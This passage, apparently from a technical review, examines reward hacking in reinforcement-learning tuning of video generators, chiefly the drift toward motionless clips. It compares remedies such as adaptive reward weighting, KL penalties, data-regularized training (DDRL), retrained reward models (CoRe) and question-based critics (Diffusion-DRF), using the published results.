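Here $\bar r_j$ is the group's mean score, $\tau_j$ is a threshold, and $h$ is a smooth increasing function such as the sigmoid. The last component has no successor, so nothing is subtracted from its index. Each component's weight is proportional to $\exp(g_j)$. TaRoS adds the weighted raw scores and then normalizes the total.

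The printed formula seems too weak to do what Li, Liang and colleagues describe. The Hoyer index is only 0.09 for scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and about 0.001 for 0.69, 0.66, 0.65 and 0.64. With $\beta = 0.3$, one of the values they tested, that difference changes a component's relative weight by less than 3 percent. The formula's first term works in the opposite direction. With a threshold of 0.75 and an ordinary sigmoid, it gives a component on which the clips average 0.95 about 9 percent more weight than one on which they average 0.60, even though the higher-scoring component has less room to improve.

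Lowering the weight of a saturated reward also matters less when the raw scores are added before normalization. If every clip gets nearly the same score on that reward, subtracting the group's mean removes almost all of its contribution. Saturation does more damage when each reward is normalized separately, because that magnifies the small differences that remain.

The results are still somewhat better than with fixed weights. The table gives VBench scores for the small Wan 2.1. The fixed-weight runs use DanceGRPO. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general-purpose vision-language model, served as an alternative judge.

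| Training | Judge | Quality score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | none | 83.15 | 79.58 |
| Fixed weights | VideoReward | 82.81 | 79.46 |
| Fixed weights | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 82.83 | 79.72 |
| TaRoS | VideoReward | 83.23 | 79.84 |
| TaRoS | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83.66 | 80.56 |

In a separate test with three reward components, fixed weights raised VideoReward's scores for motion quality and text alignment but lowered visual quality from 3.448 to 3.412. TaRoS raised all three scores, including visual quality to 3.501. When 65 raters compared TaRoS clips with clips from the untuned Wan generator, they preferred the motion quality of the TaRoS clips in 47.6 percent of answers and that of the untuned generator's clips in 18.9 percent.

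None of this shows whether the amount of motion changed, because the published tables leave out dynamic degree. On another generator, HunyuanVideo, TaRoS raised the flickering score from 99.12 to 99.43 and background consistency from 96.45 to 96.85, but clips with less motion would also have raised both scores.

### Requiring the winner to be as good on every dimension

When rewards are combined using weights, a large gain in one quality can offset a loss in another. Xu and colleagues avoid this in their DPO runs with the rule described earlier, which requires the winning clip to score at least as high as the losing one on each of VisionReward's nine dimensions. A clean clip of a still dancer then cannot beat a flawed clip of a moving one, if the scores reflect the movement.

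The rule leaves fewer pairs to train on. If nine dimensions were independent and never tied, one clip would be better on all of them in only one pair out of 256. More pairs survive in practice because the dimensions overlap and ties are common, as each score comes from a few yes-or-no questions. Even so, in the run on the smaller CogVideoX, Xu and colleagues ended with fewer than one pair for every two prompts, although each prompt allowed six comparisons.

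In their comparison on the larger CogVideoX, 1,456 of the 5,270 pairs chosen by total score alone, or 28 percent, broke the rule. To get about 5,000 pairs that obeyed it, they had to lower the threshold on the total score from 0.8 to 0.6. Developers who use the rule must therefore accept less decisive pairs or generate more clips.

The stricter pairs worked better by VisionReward's own measure. The total score rose from 4.303 to 4.573 with the rule and to 4.515 without it. With the rule, text alignment improved instead of falling, and camera motion still fell, but by less. With MaPO, another preference-training method, the dynamics score went from 0.053 before tuning to 0.055 with the rule and 0.052 without it, but those runs hardly changed the generator.

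### Weights that depend on the clip

*EmoReward* makes the most detailed case against fixed weights. A fixed weight treats a scorer as equally reliable on every video, but a facial-expression score means little when no face is visible. Strong movement can suit joy but not restrained sadness, and saturated colors may reflect a visual style rather than an emotion.

The method therefore combines seven scorers, including a vision-language judge and measures of facial and body movement, with weights that change from clip to clip. If scorer $k$ gives the score $s_k$, the emotion reward is

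$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,m_k\,g_k\,s_k}{\sum_k w_k\,m_k\,g_k}$$

The base weight $w_k$ is fixed. The gate $g_k$, between 0 and 1, depends on the current clip. It drops to zero when the evidence is missing, and it falls when the scorers that judge meaning disagree or when a subtle scene makes intensity a poor guide. The multiplier $m_k$ comes from a completed earlier training run. It is above 1, up to about 2.7, if the scorer's results in that run correlated better than average with a reference outcome, and below 1, down to about 0.37, if they correlated worse.

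The reference outcome is VideoReward's score, so the learned multipliers favor whatever agrees with that score and reflect any bias it has toward calm clips. *EmoReward* cautions that correlation with that score is not an independent measure of emotional fidelity.

The formula for combining scores may also create a new exploit. If a clip has a face score of 0.4 and a body score of 0.8, equal weights give it a reward of 0.6. If the dancer turns away and the gate drops the face score, the reward rises to 0.8. The generator could learn to hide faces that it renders badly, as in the robot clips where an object blocked the view of a failure. *EmoReward* adds a general video reward to the emotion reward, which may limit this.

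Eighteen participants rated clips that the video generator HunyuanVideo 1.5 made from 30 prompts. The table shows their ratings for emotional fidelity. The middle row gives the ratings for the generator trained with SAGE-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, using its usual video rewards.

| Version | Rated good | Rated bad |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 43.3% | 21.9% |
| Usual video rewards | 53.0% | 31.5% |
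| With *EmoReward* | 60.0% | 15.4% |

The last two rows differ in whether they use emotion scorers and in whether their weights adapt, so the gain cannot be attributed to adaptive weights alone. A separate comparison held the generator and training budget constant. On an image-based preference measure, scaled from 0 for the worst of seven policies to 1 for the best, fixed weights scored 0.03, the gates alone 1.00, and the gates with learned multipliers 0.77. This supports adjusting weights to each clip more than it supports learning them from an earlier run. But this scaling can make small differences look large, and the measure captures little about motion.

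### Choosing the weights

Most reward mixes still use weights that someone sets by hand and keeps if the benchmark results look good. *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (Zheng, Kong and colleagues, 2026), which introduced SAGE-GRPO, shows how unpredictable the effect of changing these weights can be. The researchers trained HunyuanVideo 1.5 on VideoReward's three heads, first with equal weights and then with half the weight on visual and motion quality.

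| Training method | Motion quality, equal weights | Motion quality, half weight |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE-GRPO without a KL penalty | −0.414 | −0.605 |
| SAGE-GRPO with a fixed KL penalty | −0.532 | −0.443 |
| SAGE-GRPO with its own KL penalty | −0.425 | −0.238 |

Halving the weight on motion quality lowered the score in the first row, as one would expect, but raised it in the other two. Overall, the score rose in six of the nine configurations that Zheng and colleagues tested, which included three other methods. They conclude that emphasizing text alignment gives a more reliable target. The results could also reflect chance differences between training runs. In addition, VideoReward both provided the training reward and scored the results.

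A larger set of rewards can still favor stillness if most of the individual rewards do. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* uses six rewards: visual quality, text alignment, dynamic degree, motion coherence, consistent human movement and physical plausibility. For dynamic degree, a vision-language model judges whether the intensity of motion is appropriate, and the paper credits this reward with breaking the tendency toward static clips. The other rewards, except text alignment, are easier to satisfy when little moves. Suppose slowing a clip raises each of those four scores by 0.3 standard deviations, but lowers text alignment by 0.2 and dynamic degree by 0.8. With equal weights, the total still rises by 0.2. Doubling the weight on dynamic degree would make the total fall by 0.6 instead, but it would also double the reward for any shaking or flicker that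 the model misclassifies as movement.

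## Penalties, data anchors and retrained reward models

Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and limit how far tuning moves the generator, or they can keep updating the reward model so that its scores stay meaningful for the generator's current clips. Limits are common and require few extra resources, but they mostly delay reward hacking. Retraining the reward model addresses one cause of reward hacking, though the evidence that it protects motion comes from short runs on a small generator.

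### KL penalties, LoRA and early stopping

When Wu and colleagues updated all of their generator's weights, training was unstable and led to reward hacking. They therefore relied on early stopping and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $B$ has few columns and $A$ has few rows, 128 each in their runs. A 2,048 × 2,048 matrix $W$ contains about 4.2 million weights, but $B$ and $A$ together contain about 0.5 million. Early stopping ends training before the clips get worse.

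The ordinary DPO run reduced motion in the clips even though it used LoRA and lasted only 1,000 steps. LoRA restricts how the weights can change, but even a small change can slow every clip.

A KL penalty limits the change in the clips themselves. The objective with this penalty has a known best solution:

$$p^*(x_0\mid y) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0\mid y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_0,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

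Suppose one in five of a generator's dancer clips is nearly still, and the reward is 1 for a still clip and 0 for a moving one. The solution then contains the following share of still clips:

| $\beta$ | Still clips after tuning |
|---|---|
| 2 | 29% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 97% |

A larger $\beta$ keeps the generator closer to its starting point, but the generator produces more still clips than before at every value of $\beta$, because the penalty doesn't change which clips score higher.

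*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports a similar limitation in image generators. Rewards based on human preferences led to recurring styles and colors, and rewards that checked for requested objects led to missing backgrounds. A KL penalty made the reward rise more slowly, but runs with and without the penalty showed similar faults once they had reached comparable rewards. Liang and colleagues give no measurements for this comparison. Adding a second reward also only delayed the problem in their runs, so they still recommend early stopping.

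The result is somewhat surprising because the KL solution is the closest to the starting model among all distributions with the same average reward. If a less drastic change could raise the reward as much, the penalty should favor it. Perhaps the hack was the smallest change that raised the reward in these image generators.

The finding may carry over to motion, and a KL penalty may be even weaker against stillness than against strange image artifacts. If one clip in five is already nearly still, a generator that makes only such clips has a KL divergence of $\ln 5$, or about 1.6, from its starting point. The divergence would be $\ln 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 13.8, if it made only clips with a grid pattern that used to appear in one clip in a million.

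The result also may not apply to video. Broad movement takes shape in the early denoising steps, so a penalty that weights those steps heavily might protect it. In the face-similarity runs by Shen and colleagues, a KL penalty prevented most of the stiff faces, but it also lowered the face-similarity score, so the runs were not compared at equal reward. A direct test would tune a video generator with and without the penalty, stop both runs at the same reward, and compare dynamic degree.

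Other work on images is more favorable to KL penalties. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that an adaptive penalty led to fewer blank white backgrounds while rewards stayed high. *iADD* (2026) compared diversity at a fixed reward and reward at a fixed diversity. A KL penalty made hacking less severe but did not match the paper's own method, which has no KL term.

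The strongest counterexample is *GARDO* (2025). It applies the penalty only to samples with the most uncertain rewards, and updates the reference model during training so that the penalty does not stop progress. Penalizing about 10 percent of the samples was enough to prevent hacking in its image experiments. The method might work less well against motion suppression. A reward model that has learned to score calm clips highly may do so with little uncertainty, so those clips would escape the penalty. The reference model could also generate slightly calmer clips after each update, which would permit a gradual loss of motion.

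Some video developers combine several of these limits. *KVPO* (2026) tunes generators that make long videos piece by piece. It uses a KL penalty and three rewards, and skips an update when no new candidate scores higher than the original version. This guards against bad batches, but the update goes ahead if a nearly motionless candidate gets the highest reward.

### Moving the penalty onto data

The usual KL penalty also has a weakness in how developers calculate it. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, point out that it uses clips from the model being trained. In the notation of a model that predicts noise, it is

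$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\Vert p_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\sum_t w_t\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t)\rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the noise predictions of the tuned and frozen models, and $w_t$ is a fixed weight for each step. As the reward pushes the generator toward unusual clips, the frozen model has to make predictions for noisy latents unlike any it encountered in pretraining. Its predictions there are unreliable. If both models make similar predictions, the penalty is small even when the finished clip looks bad. Small differences at each step can also add up to a large change over the whole sampling process.

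Ye, Zheng and colleagues tested this with a strong penalty, $\beta = 0.1$. The measured KL divergence leveled off midway through training, but unrealistic noise textures still appeared later.

Their method, data-regularized diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL), reverses the direction of the KL divergence and calculates it on a collection of chosen videos:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{data}}\Vert p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{data}}[\log p_{\mathrm{data}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{data}}[\log p_\theta]$$

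The first term does not depend on the generator, so training only has to make the data more probable under the model. To do this, the method adds noise to each video in the usual way and compares each denoising step of the generator with the correct one. Both are Gaussian distributions with the same spread, so the KL divergence between them depends only on the squared distance between their means. Written in terms of noise, that distance becomes the ordinary diffusion loss:

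$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p_{\mathrm{data}}\Vert p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x_t\sim \mathrm{data}}\sum_t w_t\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_t,t)-\epsilon\rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

$\tilde p_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution of the videos together with their noisy versions $\tilde x_t$. The target is now $\epsilon$, the noise that the training code added, so it is correct by construction. The method no longer needs predictions from a frozen model, and the noisy latents come from real videos instead of from a generator that may have drifted.

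Reversing the direction of the KL divergence also changes the penalty for losing variety. Suppose 80 percent of clips move, both in the data and in the starting model's output. The table shows the KL divergence in each direction as moving clips become rarer.

| Moving clips after tuning | Penalty on the model's own clips | Penalty on data |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 1.34 | 1.91 |
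| 1% | 1.54 | 3.19 |
| 0.1% | 1.60 | 5.03 |

The usual penalty levels off at about 1.6, but the penalty on data keeps growing because the generator assigns less and less probability to the videos in the collection. In principle, this should protect motion better. But the protection depends on the collection, and videos with little motion would anchor the generator to similar clips. Experiments on images also show that samples from the starting model can replace real data. If the starting model already makes too many still clips, using its samples would preserve the problem.

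Each update adds the diffusion loss on data to the usual GRPO term, which favors clips with a positive advantage. In theory, reversing the KL direction would change the optimal solution, so Ye, Zheng and colleagues transform the reward to restore the exponential form given earlier. Their practical version omits this transformation, so the proof does not exactly apply to their training runs.

### What DDRL's human evaluations found

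The team tuned two versions of NVIDIA's Cosmos2.5, with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters. The reward was either the average of VideoReward's three scores or the average of five VBench scores. They compared DDRL with DanceGRPO, which they ran without a KL penalty, and Flow-GRPO, which has one.

Fifteen people cast about 9,600 votes without knowing which model had made each clip. About half of them were co-authors on the paper. In all 24 comparisons, DDRL won more often than it lost, by margins of 3.1 to 22.9 percentage points. If the votes were evenly spread, each comparison had about 400, so the smallest margins could be due to chance. DDRL's consistent lead across comparisons is better evidence, although the same DDRL clips may appear in several of them.

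The table shows VideoReward's scores for text-to-video clips from the smaller model. The last column gives each version's margin against DDRL in the human vote.

| Version | Text alignment | Motion quality | Visual quality | Vote margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1.69 | −0.45 | −0.01 | −22.9 |
| DanceGRPO | 1.50 | 0.16 | 0.49 | −10.5 |
| Flow-GRPO | 1.67 | −0.43 | −0.02 | −6.7 |
| DDRL | 1.76 | −0.19 | 0.24 | 0 |

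DanceGRPO had the highest average reward, but voters preferred DDRL's clips, which Ye, Zheng and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. In direct votes after a longer run of 256 iterations, people preferred the untuned model to both competing methods, which supports this interpretation. The main comparison stopped at 128 iterations, partly to limit this damage. In seven of its eight settings, DanceGRPO lost to DDRL by less than the untuned model did, which suggests indirectly that the shorter DanceGRPO runs had usually improved the clips.

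The Flow-GRPO row also shows that a KL penalty can limit reward gains. At $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty reduced the worst artifacts, but the smaller model's average reward hardly changed.

The published evaluations do not measure the amount of motion. The VBench reward covers subject consistency, background consistency, smoothness, aesthetic quality and imaging quality, but not dynamic degree. In the smaller model's text-to-video clips, subject consistency rose from 0.94 to 0.96 with DDRL, which could mean fewer errors, less movement, or both. The voters gave an overall preference, so they could have preferred a cleaner clip that moved less.

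DanceGRPO's scores are also consistent with a loss of motion. Its motion-quality score rose while its text-alignment score fell, the same pattern that Li, Gao and colleagues found when they froze edited clips. However, the DDRL team describes the DanceGRPO clips as over-colored and over-stylized, which could also explain the lower text alignment.

DDRL adds little computation if it calculates the diffusion loss once per clip instead of at every trained step, and it does not keep a frozen model in memory. With twice as many iterations, the once-per-clip version had about the same text-to-video reward as the full version (0.636 against 0.627) but a lower image-to-video reward (0.143 against 0.180). DDRL's main additional requirement is a suitable set of videos.

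The diffusion loss may also be a useful warning sign. When it rose by more than 10 percent after tuning, the outputs mostly showed reward hacking. But it might miss motion suppression, because a generator could denoise real moving videos well and yet rarely produce such videos from pure noise.

### How a latent reward model loses its validity

*CoRe* studies hacking in latent reward models, which score a noisy latent directly instead of decoding it into frames. This saves computation but makes the reward easier to exploit, because the gradient can adjust the latent in tiny steps without passing through the decoder. In *CoRe*, the reward model also uses features from inside the generator, so updating the generator can change the features on which the score depends.

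The researchers trained a reward model on preference pairs, froze it, and used it to tune the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 by backpropagating the reward through one denoising step. Without an anchor, the clips began to blur after 15 updates, showed grid patterns by update 24 and collapsed by update 100.

They then added an ordinary flow-matching loss on their training videos, a data anchor similar to the one in DDRL. The clips lasted longer but gradually lost their motion.

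| Update | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

With 72 test clips, this means the number of dynamic clips fell from 49 to 20. A data anchor therefore does not always preserve motion, despite the favorable calculation above. The diffusion loss averages errors over all pixels and noise levels, so its gradient may be too weak to outweigh the reward.

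*CoRe* attributes the failure to a shift in the generator's output. As tuning changed the generator, its clips moved away from the range that the reward model had learned to rank and into a region of the reward model's feature space where no training example had corrected the score. The features of generated clips also became more alike. Their typical distance from one another fell from 1.16 times that of real clips at the start to 0.74 times by update 1,000.

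In a larger sample from a fixed-reward run, only 1.3 percent of each clip's nearest neighbors came from the other group, real or generated. The generated clips had uniformly high scores and lay beyond the high-scoring end of the real clips' range.

This explanation fits the grid patterns well but is less convincing for the loss of motion, because still clips are more familiar to a reward model than grid patterns are. Generated clips also scored higher than real ones before tuning, 0.666 against 0.551.

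The labels may have been part of the problem. The pairs came from VideoDPO, whose labels had already reduced motion when researchers used them to tune VideoCrafter2. A reward model could have learned the same bias from them and scored videos just as it was trained to. *CoRe* also calls these clips real videos, but VideoDPO built its pairs from generated ones, so it is unclear how much motion the data anchor contained.

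The paper's results for the fixed reward are also inconsistent. Dynamic degree at update 500 is 54.17 in one table but about 67 or 68 in two others, and a plot described as the anchored run shows no clear rise in reward over 2,500 updates. These results may come from different runs. The paper therefore documents that motion may be lost, but the size and timing of the loss are uncertain.

### Retraining the reward model on new clips

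*CoRe* keeps retraining the reward model as the generator changes. Each round updates the small scoring network on top of the shared features ten times, using a new generated clip each time, and then updates the generator once. The discriminators in SHIFT, by Ye, Yang and colleagues, adapt to new faults in a similar way.

If the reward model only had to distinguish generated clips from real ones, it could do so by detecting some trace that viewers never notice. The generator would then learn to remove the trace without getting better. *CoRe* therefore adds examples that it treats as real but poor, such as static or unstable clips. With $\ell$ as the reward model's score before conversion to the 0-to-1 scale, the training loss is

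$$\mathcal{L}_R = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\big(1+e^{\ell(\hat x)-\ell(x^+)}\big)\right] + 0.5\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\big(1+e^{\ell(x^-)-\ell(x^+)}\big)\right]$$

Here $\hat x$ is the generated clip, $x^+$ a good example and $x^-$ a poor one, all with the same amount of noise. The first term teaches the model to score the good example above the generated clip. The second teaches it to score the good example above the poor one, so looking real is not enough for a high score. This second comparison stays useful when generated clips become hard to distinguish from real ones.

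The generator's loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \ell(x^+)-\ell(\hat x))\big] + \lambda_k\,\mathbb{E}\left[1-e^{-\lVert z(\hat x)-z(x^+)\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\right] + \lambda_{\mathrm{fm}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM}}$$

1. The relative target asks the generated clip to score as high as the good example for the same prompt, and gives no reward for going further.
2. The kernel anchor pulls the generated clip's features $z$ toward those of the good example.
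3. The flow-matching loss keeps the generator able to denoise the training videos.

The relative target considerably reduces the pressure on the generator to raise its reward score. An earlier version set a target score of 0.9 for every clip, but the retrained reward model gave both real and generated clips about 0.55, so every update still pushed the generator toward higher scores. With the relative target, the reward term was zero on 44 percent of the generator's updates.

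Retraining the reward model alone did not prevent the loss of motion. The table compares the full method with runs that retrained the reward model but used the 0.9 target and no kernel anchor.

| Run | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| Slow learning rate, step 300 | 89.67 | 63.75 | 95.59 |
| Slow learning rate, step 400 | 77.78 | 65.60 | 96.59 |
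| Slow learning rate, step 750 | 19.44 | 62.10 | 97.50 |
| Fast learning rate, step 350 | 83.72 | 62.71 | 94.57 |
| Fast learning rate, step 450 | 16.67 | 57.61 | 97.07 |
| Full *CoRe*, step 600 | 86.72 | 64.40 | 92.89 |

In both runs without the full method, motion first rose well above its starting value and then collapsed. Subject consistency rose as the clips stopped moving. A developer who checked the slow run only at step 300 would have concluded that the method increased motion.

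The researchers also continued the slow run from step 300 with preference pairs about motion, but dynamic degree still fell to 47.2 by step 400. Averaging the generator's weights over recent updates slowed the fall, leaving dynamic degree at 58.3. Better examples of motion were evidently not enough to prevent the decline while the generator was still being trained toward a score it could not reach.

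The full method ended at 86.72, with lower imaging quality and subject consistency than before tuning. More movement explains part of the drop in consistency, since still clips stayed at about 0.98 while moving clips fell from 0.95 to 0.90. It does not explain all of the drop in imaging quality, which also fell on still clips, from 70.4 to 66.2. The paper suggests that the generator was imitating the look of its training videos.

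The exact size of the gain in motion is uncertain. The appendix lists all the runs and gives 81.9 or 84.7 for the full method, depending on the weight of the kernel anchor, rather than 86.72. The text mentions an increase from 50 to about 60 moving clips out of 72, which fits the appendix better. All three scores are above the starting value of 68.06.

What caused the gain is less clear. The full method did not start from the original generator. It started from the slow run at step 300, when dynamic degree was already close to 90, and retrained only the scoring network before continuing. From that same starting point, the generator's next updates led to these results:

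| Generator's objective | Dynamic degree at the end |
|---|---|
| Target of 0.9 | 56.9 |
| Relative target | 69.4 |
| Relative target and kernel anchor | 81.9 or 84.7 |

The full method therefore seems to have preserved most of an earlier increase rather than created a new one. The relative target slowed the decline, and the kernel anchor nearly stopped it. *CoRe* attributes the anchor's effect to the generator copying camera and object movement from the matching video, so imitating data may matter as much as retraining the reward.

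A run with the kernel anchor and flow-matching loss but no reward would help separate these effects. A longer run is also needed, because the final stage lasted at most 200 generator updates, whereas the slow run took 450 updates to fall from 89.67 to 19.44. The method needed only about eight hours of GPU time on a small generator.

### A frozen critic with many questions

*Diffusion-DRF* keeps its reward model fixed but makes the feedback more detailed. The reward model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model with no further training on preferences. It therefore has not learned from preference pairs in which calm clips won, though it may have other biases.

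An automatic system turns each caption into yes-or-no questions about fit to the prompt, physical plausibility and visual quality. Each question has a fixed reference answer of "yes" with a short explanation. If the caption describes a dancer's leap, a question might ask whether she leaps, and the reference answer would explain what the leap should look like. For questions about physical plausibility and visual quality, the critic also receives a real video that matches the caption.

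Training then changes the generated clip so that the critic assigns a higher probability to the reference answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\log p\big(y_i^{(k)}\mid \text{clip},\, q_i,\, y_i^{(<k)}\big)$$

Here $q_i$ is a question, $y_i^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th token (a word or word fragment) of its reference answer, $y_i^{(<k)}$ is the part of the answer before it, and $N$ is the total number of tokens. Questions about physics and visual quality also include the matching real video. The gradient passes through the critic, the decoder and the last four denoising steps.

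The explanations give the generator more specific feedback than a yes-or-no answer. In a test with 200 clips, the researchers inserted blur, noise or a brief freeze into a small region. The damaged regions filled about 10 percent of the video but received 25 percent of the gradient, about 2.5 times their share. With only yes-or-no answers, they received 1.3 times their share. This suggests that the critic can locate some faults, but the published figures don't separate freezes from blur and noise or show whether the gradient would restore the missing movement.

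The single-prompt test mentioned earlier compares Diffusion-DRF most directly with PickScore and VideoReward. It used prompts on which the untuned generator had failed. Tuning with PickScore or VideoReward changed the style or distorted the picture, and the clips still matched the prompt poorly. With Diffusion-DRF, the clip followed the prompt without visible distortion. The comparison consists of example clips, so it shows that these failures can occur but not how often.

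Training on a full set of prompts provides stronger evidence. The table shows results on VBench-2.0, using the best checkpoint of each run.

| Training reward | Overall score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 52.99 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 49.62 | 29.5 |
| VideoReward | 53.55 | 52.4 |
| Diffusion-DRF | 55.38 | 64.4 |

Sixteen people also compared clips from Diffusion-DRF with clips from the untuned generator. They judged that the Diffusion-DRF clips followed the prompt better in 29 percent of cases and worse in 17 percent, and rated the rest as ties. They did not compare Diffusion-DRF with the other rewards.

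These results do not include dynamic degree. On VBench-2.0, the camera-motion score rose from 20.68 to 24.69 and the rational-motion score from 37.36 to 40.23. Both gains are evidence against a general collapse into still clips, but neither score measures how much the subjects move. The critic received only 10 of each clip's 49 frames, so it could miss brief stutters.

Training on only one of the three groups of questions lowered the overall score below that of the untuned generator, while training on any two raised it. Without the matching real videos, or with videos from other captions, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

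*Diffusion-DRF* still collapsed after about 3,000 steps, though the paper reports that earlier methods collapsed in fewer than 200. Its critic never changes, so the generator can eventually find clips that exploit it. Longer, more detailed reasoning helped only temporarily, with the score falling from 54.85 after 2,000 steps to 51.89 after 3,000.

### Delaying hacking or removing its cause

The remedies differ in what they restrict, how well researchers have tested their effect on motion, and what they cost.

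| Remedy | Evidence on motion | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA and early stopping | Ordinary DPO still lost motion | Training may end before useful gains |
| KL penalty on the model's own clips | No comparison at equal reward on video | A frozen model in memory and slower improvement |
| DDRL | Not measured | A collection of suitable videos |
| *CoRe* | Preserved most of an earlier gain in a short run | Repeated reward updates and some loss of image quality |
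| *Diffusion-DRF* | Only indirect measures | Matching real videos and more training time |

Diffusion-DRF's selected checkpoint took 158 GPU-hours to train, compared with 50 for VideoReward. Most of the difference comes from training for three times as many steps, since each step takes almost the same time with either reward. *CoRe*'s eight hours are not directly comparable because its hardware and setup were different.

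Whether a remedy removes the cause of motion suppression depends on why the reward favors still clips. A reward model may judge the original generator's clips correctly and become inaccurate only as tuning changes them. Retraining the reward model on new clips addresses that problem, and *CoRe* is the most direct attempt. LoRA, early stopping and a KL penalty only delay when the generator starts producing clips the reward model misjudges. DDRL's data loss also leaves the reward unchanged, but it can directly counteract the decline in motion if the chosen videos contain enough movement.

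A reward model may instead have learned from the start that calm clips are better. In that case, limiting the generator reduces the effect of the bias but doesn't correct it, and retraining on new clips can preserve the bias if the labels stay the same. *CoRe*'s static examples could help, because they teach the model that a clip can look real and still deserve a low score. The paper does not test the method without them, so their effect on motion is unknown.
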